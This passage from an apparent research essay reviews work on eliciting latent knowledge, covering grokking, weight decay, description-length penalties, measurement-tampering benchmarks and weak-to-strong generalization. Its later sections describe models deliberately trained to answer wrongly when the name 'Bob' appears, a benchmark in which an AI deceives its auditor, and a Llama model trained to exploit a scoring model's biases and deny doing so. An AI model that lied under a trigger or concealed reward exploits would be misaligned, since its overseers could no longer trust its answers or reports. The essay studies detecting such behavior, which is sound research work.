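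Networks improve most when they are shown every step. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) used all 2^18 = 262,144 rules that can be written in the same 18 entries as Life. Their networks were given eight successive states of an 8-by-8 grid and had to predict the next eight. A forecast counted as correct only if all 512 cells were right, so a network that got 99.9% of cells right would still get about two forecasts in five wrong. Some networks trained on Life alone. Others trained on half of the rules and then had to infer an unfamiliar rule from the eight states they were given.

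| Network | Parameters | Correct forecasts, Life | Correct forecasts, unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 116,000 | 100% | 18.9% |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 925,000 | 100% | 85.6% |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 6,580,000 | 100% | 52.7% |
| Diffusion | 86,000 | 24.9% | 0% |
| Transformer that stores each situation with its outcome | 2,600 | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary networks can therefore run Life exactly if they produce one state at a time. The network in the last row of the table needs only 2,600 parameters because its design suits the task. It records each combination of cell state and neighbor count with what followed, and looks up the matching combination to make a forecast. The eight-layer transformer has more than 2,000 times as many parameters but was right only about half the time on unfamiliar rules.

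The diffusion network in the table refines all eight future states together, so it never finishes one state before using it to compute the next. Guo and Liu took a deeper network of this kind and made it complete the states in order. Its success rate on Life rose from 42.2% to 99.9% with no change to its weights. The weights already contained what the network needed to follow the law, but refining the states together had kept the network from using it.

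These networks may also infer the law from their input instead of storing it in their weights. A network that can handle any of 262,144 rules stores a method for finding rules and uses it to work out the current one from what it sees. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) studies one-dimensional automata. It removes some entries of a rule from the training labels, so a network can learn them only through the errors that wrong guesses cause at later steps. The paper concludes that transformers can recover rules this way, which they could not do just by interpolating between examples.

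### Good forecasts of orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits, which follow a compact physical law. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new solar systems.

They then tested whether the network had organized what it had learned around masses, relative positions and velocities, which together determine the motion in Newton's theory. They trained it a little further on small datasets whose answers depended only on these quantities, and checked how it extended the answers to new orbits. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

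When Vafa and colleagues trained the network to give the force on each planet, its answers were poor. They searched for a formula to fit its answers in each of five samples of solar systems and found a different one each time. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), where *m*₁ is a mass, so the force did not depend on distance. For a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

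This shows that the network did not use Newton's law when it learned a new task. The law could still be in its weights in a form that this kind of training doesn't bring out. Data from some orbits also can't identify the law. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) points out that on a circular orbit, gravity and a suitable spring produce exactly the same motion. Elliptical orbits do distinguish them, because the sun lies at a focus of the ellipse under gravity and at its center under a spring.

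Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the training in *From Kepler to Newton* and got a different result. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting representations, so their network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and did so only roughly. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to past positions during training, which kept small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see. The table shows how well a linear readout of the network's internal state recovered the force and the shape of the ellipse, where 1 is perfect.

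| Positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network that sees only two positions has to work out the force, because the next position is roughly the current one, plus the last displacement, plus a term proportional to the force. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did. Fitting an ellipse also gave more accurate long forecasts, because it is less sensitive to noise. Developers who chose between these networks by forecast accuracy would therefore pick the one that represents the law less well.

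The orbit experiments, however, don't test a law whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on one another, and Liu, Sanborn and colleagues simulated a single planet. A planet's whole future path is therefore a single ellipse, which gives the network a short alternative to the law that takes little compute. If several bodies pulled strongly on one another, no fixed ellipse would fit, and a network with limited compute might need a much longer collection of shortcuts, as it did with rule 54.

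### How much specificity credit comes back?

In the earlier example, the translator needed over 900,000 bits more credit than the simulator received. A 200-bit law can't provide that much, but a predictor that has learned many patterns might, if the translator uses the same patterns.

Finzi and colleagues think predictors of natural data will usually be long, because a short program that simulated the physics instead would take too much compute to run. They therefore expect more compute to reveal more structure in natural data, and regard the sudden drop with rule 54 as uncommon. From published scaling laws they derive a formula for the epiplexity of a dataset when compute is unlimited but the predictor can learn only from a limited amount of data. For a trillion tokens of text, the formula gives about 90 billion bits. The area method behind this figure tends to give estimates several times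 too high, but even a thousandth of the figure would be far more than 900,000 bits. However, only the bits that help with translation count, and much of what a predictor learns about text has nothing to do with where a diamond is.

The credit can vanish again if developers measure it by the shortest possible description. Training is deterministic once the random seeds are fixed, so for rule 54, a short program could generate rows from the rule, train the network on them and print its exact weights, including every pattern it had learned. The shortest description of the predictor would then be little longer than the rule and the training code, and the credit can't exceed that length.

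A time limit well below the length of the training run would rule out this program. Developers would then measure the reporter's length given the predictor, and a predictor that stores patterns can make an honest reporter shorter. If the predictor already contains a description of a glider, a short, fast reporter can point to that description instead of storing the pattern or searching for it. So limiting compute can help the honest reporter, even though the predictor still has a short description if running time is ignored.

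The sudden drop with rule 54 is a more practical concern. Developers might find that a penalty selects the honest reporter for one predictor, then train a slightly larger predictor that works through the steps. It would forecast better but no longer store the patterns, and the same penalty could then select the human simulator. Predictors that write out long reasoning are the most likely to make this change.

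### Are the learned patterns close to human concepts?

A store of patterns would help more if people recognized them, and there is good reason to expect that they would recognize some. People can't follow billions of cells either, so they look for gliders, and a network with too little compute would benefit from the same shortcut. Transformers learned ellipses from long records of an orbit, as Kepler did from similar data.

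Chess experiments give some indirect support. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on game records with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Estimated epiplexity was higher when the position came first, an order that makes the task harder because the network has to infer how the players reached that position. With further training, both kinds of network solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those given the position first were much better at judging which side was ahead. The predictor with more structure was easier to adapt to a question people care about. Finzi and colleagues caution that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee this for any particular task, since a network may learn a lot of structure that the task doesn't need.

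Vafa and colleagues found contrary evidence in Othello. They trained networks to continue records of the game and later to reconstruct the board. Many reconstructed boards were wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had recovered what the paper calls "enough of" the board to predict what could come next. A video predictor might likewise keep only enough information about the room to predict the picture, and lose track of a hidden diamond. Its shortcuts could be accurate and require little computation without matching any object that people have a word for.

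None of these experiments attached a reporter to the trained network, so they don't show which reporter a penalty would select. Rule 54 would suit such a test because experimenters know the state of every cell and can mark every glider. They could train a reporter on cases that a limited observer labels correctly, then check its answers on cases that fool the observer. Running the test on both direct and looped predictors would show whether a penalty that works when the predictor stores patterns still works when it follows the rule.

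## Which algorithm small networks learn under weight decay

Developers usually use weight decay, the penalty on squared weights, as a stand-in for description length. Weight decay would select an honest reporter for its simplicity only if, among algorithms that fit the training data equally well, it favored the one with the shortest description. Researchers have studied this selection most closely in modular addition, where they know the competing algorithms and every correct answer.

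### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with hours numbered 0 to 11, 9 + 7 = 4, because 16 is 4 more than a full circle. The standard experiment uses a clock with 113 positions, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. Researchers train a network on some of these pairs and their answers, then test it on the rest.

One algorithm memorizes the training answers as a table, which is no help with any other sum. The other turns numbers into angles. Each hour on the twelve-hour clock is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 7 is 210°. They add up to 480°, a full turn plus 120°, and 120° is the position of 4. A network can do this by representing each angle by its sine and cosine, and combining them with the identity

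cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and the matching identity for sines. It then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the sum. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbors score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. A second dial, on which each hour is 150° instead of 30°, helps to separate them:

| Candidate for 9 + 7 | 30° dial | 150° dial | Total |
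|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 or 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 11 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With one dial, the correct answer leads by 0.13. With two, it leads by 1. On a clock with 113 positions, a single dial gives a lead of only 0.0015, so a network would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500 to put the correct answer ten points ahead. That takes large weights, and a network can get the same lead with smaller ones by using several dials. (Researchers call them frequencies.)

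### A rule that appears thousands of epochs late

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with about 226,000 weights on 30% of the sums, or roughly 3,830. They trained it for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. The network had memorized the training answers by about epoch 1,400, but did badly on the other sums until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden, late generalization *grokking*.

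Nanda and colleagues then found that the network used five of the 56 possible frequencies. A weighted sum of cosines at those frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in its scores. Removing any one of the five from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

The researchers also used the five frequencies to examine earlier stages of training. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the loss on both the training and the test sums hardly changed. But the training loss measured with the five frequencies removed from the scores rose steadily, so the network was already relying less on its table and more on rotation. The test loss fell sharply only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the remains of the table disappeared. The sum of squared weights fell throughout both periods, and fastest in the second.

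When trained on 10% or 20% of the sums, the network did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50% it generalized late, and with 60% or more it generalized immediately. On a clock with 401 positions, the network trained on 30% of the sums, about 48,000 examples, and learned the rule without memorizing first.

### Why the rule can have smaller weights

Varma, Shah and colleagues proposed in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that weight decay drives the change. They call the part of a network that carries out one algorithm a *circuit*. One circuit is more *efficient* than another if it produces equally large scores with a smaller *norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can still lower its prediction loss by raising the scores of the correct answers, which usually takes larger weights. Weight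 decay of strength α adds a penalty of ½α × norm² to the prediction loss. If two circuits produce the same scores with norms of 10 and 20, their penalties are 50α and 200α. Gradient descent can then lower the total loss by strengthening the first circuit and weakening the second.

This explains a late change only if the efficient circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, one correct on every input and the other only on the training inputs. Gradient descent adjusted how strongly each table contributed. When the first table was more efficient but slower to learn, it began to replace the second at about step 2,500. When both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay, and when the first was less efficient, it never took over.

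The theory also predicts that memorizing should win when the dataset is small enough. Memorizing should take larger weights as the dataset grows, because the network has to store each new example, while the rotation rule already covers new examples. Varma and colleagues tested this on the 113-position clock. They trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorized, and compared them with networks that relied almost entirely on rotation. For scores of a given size, the memorizing networks' norm rose with the number of examples, while the rotation networks' norm stayed flat. The norms also varied considerably with the random starting weights, and the best memorizing networks were more efficient than some rotation networks.

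Below some critical dataset size, then, the table should be the more efficient circuit, so a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorizing if it continues training on fewer examples than that. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they got every sum right, then continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining sums collapsed, often to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. They found the same reversal, which they call *ungrokking*, in other arithmetic tasks and in tasks about combining permutations.

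Ungrokking is the best evidence that weight decay selects between algorithms. In ordinary grokking, a network might memorize first only because a lookup table is easier to find. In the ungrokking experiments, the network started with the rule and lost it, although the rule still fitted all the data.

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six settled at partial accuracy, including one at 83%. Others stayed at partial accuracy for millions of epochs before reaching perfect accuracy.

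The critical size also depends on a network's starting weights. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that started with the rule fell to 70% only at 800 to 1,000 examples. The starting point would make no difference if training always found the lowest total. Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

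Varma and colleagues' theory implies that the strength of weight decay should not affect which circuit a network ends up with, since it multiplies the penalties on both circuits equally. Their ungrokking results are consistent with this, as accuracy fell at the same dataset size for every strength they tried. But on clock arithmetic with 53 positions, Nanda and colleagues found that networks never generalized at strength 1 and did at strength 5. They suggest that removing a small memorized table takes a stronger penalty. Under Varma and colleagues' theory, the runs at strength 1 may instead have stopped too early, because weaker decay slows the switch from memorizing to generalizing.

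### Other routes to the rule

Networks also learn the rule under *dropout*, which switches off a random share of their neurons at each training step. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, training three networks at a rate of 20% and three at 50%, and all six generalized late. These networks used between five and nine frequencies, compared with two to five under weight decay, so the regularizer affected how the networks carried out the rule.

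An L1 penalty, which applies to the absolute size of the weights, did not lead to late generalization at any of the three strengths Nanda and colleagues tried. L1 pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the resulting network seems closer to a short description than one full of small weights. But the rotation algorithm spreads each frequency over many neurons. Nanda and colleagues suspect that dropout and weight decay encourage this spreading and that L1 prevents it. If so, weight decay led the network to the rule here because it favors many small weights, a tendency Hubinger regarded as a defect in the two-headed method.

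The first experiments found no generalization without a regularizer unless the dataset was large. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced this partly to rounding errors. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can lower its loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, without changing any answers. When the correct answer's score is roughly 16 points ahead of the others, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the remaining error to zero, and the correct answer stops contributing to learning.

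Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential function that turns scores into probabilities with one that grows more slowly. Networks trained this way without weight decay generalized late on three standard tasks, while the norm of their weights rose substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of each update that only scales up the scores, and networks generalized quickly, without first overfitting. Encoding the numbers as random 14-bit codes also removed the delay.

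A network can therefore learn the rule without its weights falling. Weight decay may help partly by keeping the scores small enough that rounding errors don't stop learning. This doesn't explain ungrokking, however, because rounding errors wouldn't make a network lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent has its own regularizing effect, which adds to that of weight decay.

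Recent experiments with standard training methods still find that weight decay helps networks generalize, but only within a range. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), every network trained with the Adam optimizer and weight decay of up to 0.003 generalized late, and no network trained without weight decay did so in the time allowed. At 0.01, the networks could not fit the training set. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reports the same pattern in two-layer networks, where too strong a penalty can shrink every weight to zero. It also reports that AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies the decay separately, needs about 1,000 times as much weight decay to produce similar results. The effect of a given λ therefore depends heavily on the optimizer.

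Networks may also favor simple functions before any training. In 2018, researchers at Oxford drew random weights for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs. Such a network has 2^128 possible functions, so picking functions uniformly at random would almost never produce the same one twice, yet some simple functions came up many times. In 2023 the Oxford group argued that this bias is strong enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions, and showed that larger random weights could weaken it. Later critics found that the bias depends on design choices such as the activation function, so it is not a property of neural networks in general.

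In modular addition, this built-in bias was not enough to stop standard networks from memorizing first. The bias also concerns the function a network computes, meaning its answers to all possible inputs, so it cannot favor one algorithm over another if both give the same answers everywhere.

### One algorithm or several?

Two networks can both answer every sum correctly but seem to work differently inside. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied transformers that add on a clock with 59 positions. Transformers combine information from different parts of the input through attention, which can multiply two quantities, as the rotation identity requires. Some of the networks appeared to use this method, which the researchers call the Clock. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it treated all parts of the input equally, the networks used a different method,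 the Pizza.

The Pizza method averages two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On the twelve-hour clock, 9 and 7 add up to 4. They are at 270° and 210°, so their average lies inside the circle in the direction of 240°. For 3 and 1, which also add up to 4, the average lies in the opposite direction, at 60°. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center, so the network can find the answer from the line. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, as 10 and 4 are, because their average is the center, which lies on every line.

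Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, it answered 32.8% of the sums correctly. With three circles the figure was 91.4%, and with six it was 100%.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of the attention continuously. Most networks with circular representations used the Pizza method below a certain strength and the Clock above it. This threshold was higher in wider networks. Many networks fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers met a strict test for circular representations, and no more than 12% of the deeper ones did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

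Two papers from 2025 argue that the Clock and the Pizza are variants of one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency in the networks similarly narrows the answer to an approximate set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that all the frequencies support. McCracken et al. found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. The number of frequencies grew only logarithmically with the modulus.

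In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reexamined networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped all the neurons that used the same frequency and looked at the shape of their combined inputs. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the same disc. They conclude that the Clock as originally described does not occur naturally in practice. One of their own designs, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, formed a torus.

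Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. The distinction matters less for a regularizer, since both give the right answer to every sum. But changing the architecture alone changed the network's internal method, which suggests that a penalty tested on one architecture may not lead to the same algorithm on another.

Chance also influences which frequencies a network learns. Varma and colleagues note that a network usually ends up with the frequencies that were strongest in its random starting weights, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar "lottery ticket" explanation for two-layer networks.

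### Small weights and short descriptions

The rotation rule has both smaller weights and a shorter description than a large table, so the fact that networks learn it instead of a table does not show which property mattered. The critical dataset size, above which weight decay favors the rule, helps to separate the two. An answer on the 113-position clock takes about 6.8 bits to store. The rule can be written as "(a + b) % 113", which is 13 characters or 104 bits, so a penalty on program length should favor it over a table once there are about 16 examples. A program that works by rotation would be longer, but even at 2,000 bits it would be shorter than a table of 300 answers. Yet networks that had already learned the rule fell to 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples. Weight decay appears to need several times as much data as a length penalty would before it favors the rule.

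The number of frequencies that networks learn supports the same conclusion. A single frequency is enough to identify every answer, and a program that uses one would be shorter than a program that lists five. McCracken and colleagues report that networks rarely learn such solutions, because the correct answer's lead over the other answers is too small. Weight decay favors solutions that produce large leads with small weights, even if they require a longer list of frequencies.

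In principle, a weight's norm can be unrelated to its description length. A weight between 0 and 1 can encode a whole book in its decimal places and still have a tiny norm, while a weight of 1,000 has a large norm and a very short description. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) measures description length by writing each weight as a fraction. By this measure, 0.1 (1/10) has a shorter description than the smaller weight 0.02234 (1,117/50,000).

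They compared the two kinds of penalty on six artificial languages. One consists of strings with some number of *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s. Others require correctly nested brackets or follow a small fragment of English grammar. For each language, they started training from a network that already predicted the next symbol perfectly. With a good penalty, training should keep that network or find one at least as good. They searched with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the best. The table gives the length of each network and how far its loss on test strings exceeded the best possible.

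| Language | Starting network, bits | Length penalty: bits | Length penalty: excess loss | Weight decay: bits | Weight decay: excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of *a* and *b* | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 600 | 11.4% |
| One kind of bracket | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 1,140 | 10.7% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 2,248 | 21.3% |
| Fragment of English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 1,330 | 21.0% |

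Under weight decay, the search replaced perfect networks with longer ones that fitted the training strings slightly better and the test strings worse. Much of the increase in test loss came from changes to the wiring. When only the weights could change, the excess loss under weight decay was 1.2% for strings with one kind of bracket and 0.1% for strings with equal numbers of *a* and *b*. Gradient descent also moved away from the perfect networks in the three languages where Abudy and colleagues could use it, and test loss rose under both weight decay and L1.

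The length penalty did not always keep a perfect network either. For two kinds of bracket, it replaced the perfect network with a slightly wrong one that was 252 bits shorter but needed about nine more bits to predict the training strings. For the fragment of English, the shorter network assigned zero probability to a symbol that can occur. Even a penalty that measures length well may therefore give up accuracy on rare cases to save bits, and camera tampering would be a rare case for a reporter.

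Description length is also hard to train on. Gradient descent needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the weights, but a tiny change to a weight can turn a short fraction into a long one. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) plots the penalties around a perfect network and finds that L1 and weight decay form smooth surfaces, while description length forms a highly irregular one. Abudy and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, and even then started from networks that were already perfect.

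Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, built a smooth objective for transformers that approximates description length. Like epiplexity, it is calculated by adding the bits for the network to the bits for the data. They proved that a transformer can store a program in a set of learned inputs and use its other weights as an interpreter to run it. The network's bit count can then match the program's length. As the transformer's layers and memory grow, the lowest possible total comes within a fixed number of bits of the total for the best program.

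This construction would be awkward to train, so Shaw and colleagues also designed a version that can be optimized with gradient descent. It encodes the weights using a mixture of bell curves whose positions and widths adapt during training, so weights near a few common values take fewer bits. They proved that objectives of this kind can keep the same guarantee.

On an algorithmic task, the objective favored a simple solution, a transformer with hand-constructed weights, which also worked well on new inputs. But standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to find any such solution, so the problem was the search. The guarantee applies only to the lowest total, which training may never reach.

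Weight decay is easy to optimize when training a reporter, but it measures the wrong quantity. The theoretical arguments require something closer to description length, which is much harder to minimize. An honest reporter could have the shortest description and still not be learned, because its weights are larger than another reporter's or because gradient descent never finds it.

### A human simulator is not a lookup table

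Weight decay can also select the rotation rule in modular addition more easily than it can select a direct translator over a human simulator. More data favors the rotation rule because a lookup table needs a new entry for every example. A human simulator, however, is also a general rule. It already predicts the label for any new question that people answer in the same way, so its weights need not grow with the dataset. Adding questions that people can answer correctly would leave both the simulator and the translator unchanged, so there might be no critical dataset size above which weight decay favors the translator.

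The rotation rule and the table both take little compute, and a one-layer network can carry out either in a single pass. Neither requires working out the consequences of a compact law through a long computation or locating an object among billions of variables, and neither contains a model of a person. So these experiments do not test the case in which the honest algorithm is the larger and slower one.

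If a human simulator could give equally confident answers with a smaller norm than an honest translator, the efficiency account would predict that weight decay favors the simulator. For example, if the translator had a norm of 200 and the simulator a norm of 100, weight decay would penalize the translator four times as heavily, because the penalty grows with the square of the norm. A network that began as an honest translator might drift toward imitation with further training, as the networks that had learned the rule went back to memorizing. Varma and colleagues could detect that change because they had the correct answers to the sums they left out of training. Developers would have no such answers for the questions on which an honest translator and a human simulator disagree.

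## Language models trained on answers that humans can check

To test whether a model is honest about questions that its evaluator gets wrong, researchers have to know the true answers. They can train the model with an artificially limited evaluator and reserve the true answers for the test. Several groups have built such tests for language models since 2023, including a small version of the SmartVault.

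### A diamond in a Python program

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues generated thousands of short Python programs in which a vault starts with a diamond inside. A protector and a robber each take a few actions, and the program then prints three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description that should include the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector's code has overwritten the other two measurements. All three measurements look right although the diamond is gone, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive. In a real positive, they look right and the diamond is still there.

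The training set has 5,000 trusted programs, whose measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives. A language model learns to predict the measurements for both groups. A detection method can use the programs, the measurements and the model's internal state, but not the true location of the diamond. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 50%, and so does a reporter that uses only the measurements, since they are the same for real and fake positives.

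Three more datasets have the same structure:

| Task | Model's parameters | How the measurements mislead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | 350 million | code fakes the readings | four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Will the AI in a story reach its profit target? | 1.4 billion | the AI deceives its auditor | the best method was far from perfect |
| Does a text meet a certain condition? | 7 billion | edits made for other reasons look like the edits that the condition triggers | two methods beat the baselines |
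| Is a program correct? | 2 billion | a wrong program passes all its tests | no method came close to closing the gap |

The simplest reporter in these experiments is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the values in the model's internal state. Although linear probes are about the shortest and fastest reporters anyone could train, those trained only on trusted examples were not honest on the stories. They scored well below 50%, so they tended to rate fake positives higher than real ones.

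Better methods also used the untrusted examples. One trains a probe to recognize cases where the measurements disagree, because clumsy tampering often changes some measurements and misses others. This method did best on the stories. Another method removes the direction in the internal state that separates examples with three good measurements from the rest, then trains a probe on the trusted examples using what is left. If the state were just two numbers, one tracking the measurements and the other the diamond, this would set the first to zero and force the probe to use the second.

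None of these methods penalizes the reporter's length, running time, depth or weights. A penalty on length or time could not have separated an honest probe from one that predicts the measurements, because both have the same number of weights and take the same number of steps. Weight decay could, since a probe needs only small weights to read a feature that varies widely in the internal state. But Roger and colleagues trained the model to forecast the measurements, so the forecast is probably at least as prominent as the diamond, and weight decay might well favor the wrong probe.

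The results have other limits. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering by hand, and they used the true labels to decide which methods to present in the main text. For the diamond task, they write that no method came close to a probe trained on the true labels, but their summary table lists four that did. They also used the smallest model that could predict each task's measurements accurately, so model size varied between tasks and the results don't isolate its effect.

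### Reading the answer before the model gives it

These datasets give the model no incentive to hide anything. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) studies models that give wrong answers although they can give right ones. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned (further trained) language models to make systematic errors if and only if the prompt contained the name Bob. They then trained linear probes on the models' internal states in truthful contexts and tested the probes on prompts containing Bob's name.

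Probes in the middle layers usually gave the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the difference in ranking score between truthful and untruthful contexts. It recovered 75% when the test questions were harder than the training questions.

The middle layers may have worked best because the first layers had not yet computed the answer and the last ones have to prepare the model's output. This fits the idea behind the late-variable penalty, which favors reporters that read what a predictor computes early. But Mallen and Belrose varied the depth at which a probe reads and did not penalize depth during training. They also taught their models to answer wrongly through brief fine-tuning, which may have left the middle layers largely unchanged. A model that had learned to imitate its evaluators over a long training run might not keep the correct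 answer where a probe can easily read it.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

An evaluator's mistakes can also come from a weaker model. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as a stand-in for people who supervise a system more capable than they are. They fine-tuned the small model on true labels and had it label new examples, which they then used to train a large model, the student. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on true labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives their measure of success:

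performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (large model trained on true labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the large model could reach 90%, a student that copied all the supervisor's mistakes would recover none of the gap, and one that scored 67.5% would recover a quarter of it.

Students did better than their supervisors but also copied some of the mistakes. To reduce the copying, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers:

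total = (1 − α) × mismatch with the weak label + α × mismatch with the student's own firm answer

The student's firm answer is "yes" if its probability for "yes" is above a threshold, and "no" otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the student assigns "yes" a probability of 80% while the supervisor assigns it 30%. Without the extra term, training pulls the student toward 30%. With α at 0.5, it pulls the student toward 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 100% = 65%, so the firm answer stays "yes". With α at 0.2, it pulls the student toward 44%. Once the student's probability falls below 50%, the firm answer changes to "no" and the target drops to 24%.

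With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced the student's imitation of the supervisor's errors. In some settings, the term didn't help much or made performance worse.

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight benefit with the much smaller GPT-2 models. It set α to 0.2 because its training batches were small and a stronger term might have made training unstable. Assuming the same 50% threshold and a student that fits each question separately, an α of 0.2 lets the student keep a "yes" only when the supervisor's probability is above 37.5%, which may be part of the reason for the small effect. The paper had more success with *reverse* cross-entropy, which penalizes the student for giving high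 probability to answers that its supervisor rates as unlikely. The standard loss penalizes the student for ruling out any answer that its supervisor rates as possible, so the reverse version leaves the student freer to commit to one answer.

So an added term in the loss can change whether a model copies its evaluator. The confidence term protects whatever answers the student tended to give before it was trained on the weak labels, but it doesn't measure length, running time, depth or the size of the weights.

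There may still be a connection to simplicity. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* suggests that a pretrained model may already have a concept that fits most of the labels, so that using this concept is simpler than also learning the supervisor's mistakes. In support, it cites another experiment by Burns and colleagues, in which training the student on unlabeled text related to the task before showing it any weak labels reliably improved its recovery of the truth. On this account, the relevant quantity is the number of bits the answer takes for a model that already has the concept. The specificity credit is meant to measure something close to this, but neither paper measured the number of bits.

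A student model may be less able to disagree with human evaluators than with small models. Language models learn mostly from what people write, so they probably have good concepts of both what people believe and what is true. If the human answer is more readily available to the student than the true one, the student will settle on the human answer, and the confidence term will reinforce it.

### Reviews that an outsider could not write

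The confidence term depends on the student's earlier inclinations. Developers can instead use private information to put the difference between honesty and imitation into the training data. The honest persona in *Split Personality Training* is an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers switch on only after the main model has answered. With the adapter on, the model reviews its answer and ends the review with a pass or a fail.

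The main test uses a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. Its creators trained it to exploit biases they had invented for a scoring model, and to deny doing so. One of these biases favors answers that mention a country's population in parentheses. An outside reviewer cannot tell that this is an exploit. Half of the answers in the test contained an exploit.

| Reviewer | Exploits detected | Clean answers passed |
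|---|---|---|
| The model itself, adapter off | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model itself, adapter on | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The adapter's training data included none of the invented biases, but its reviews often described the right one. That is good evidence that the adapter draws on something inside the model. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence, because the ordinary Llama had no training as a reviewer. Giving it the same adapter training would have made the comparison fairer. The reported results also come from only one training run per version and the best of two to four prompts.

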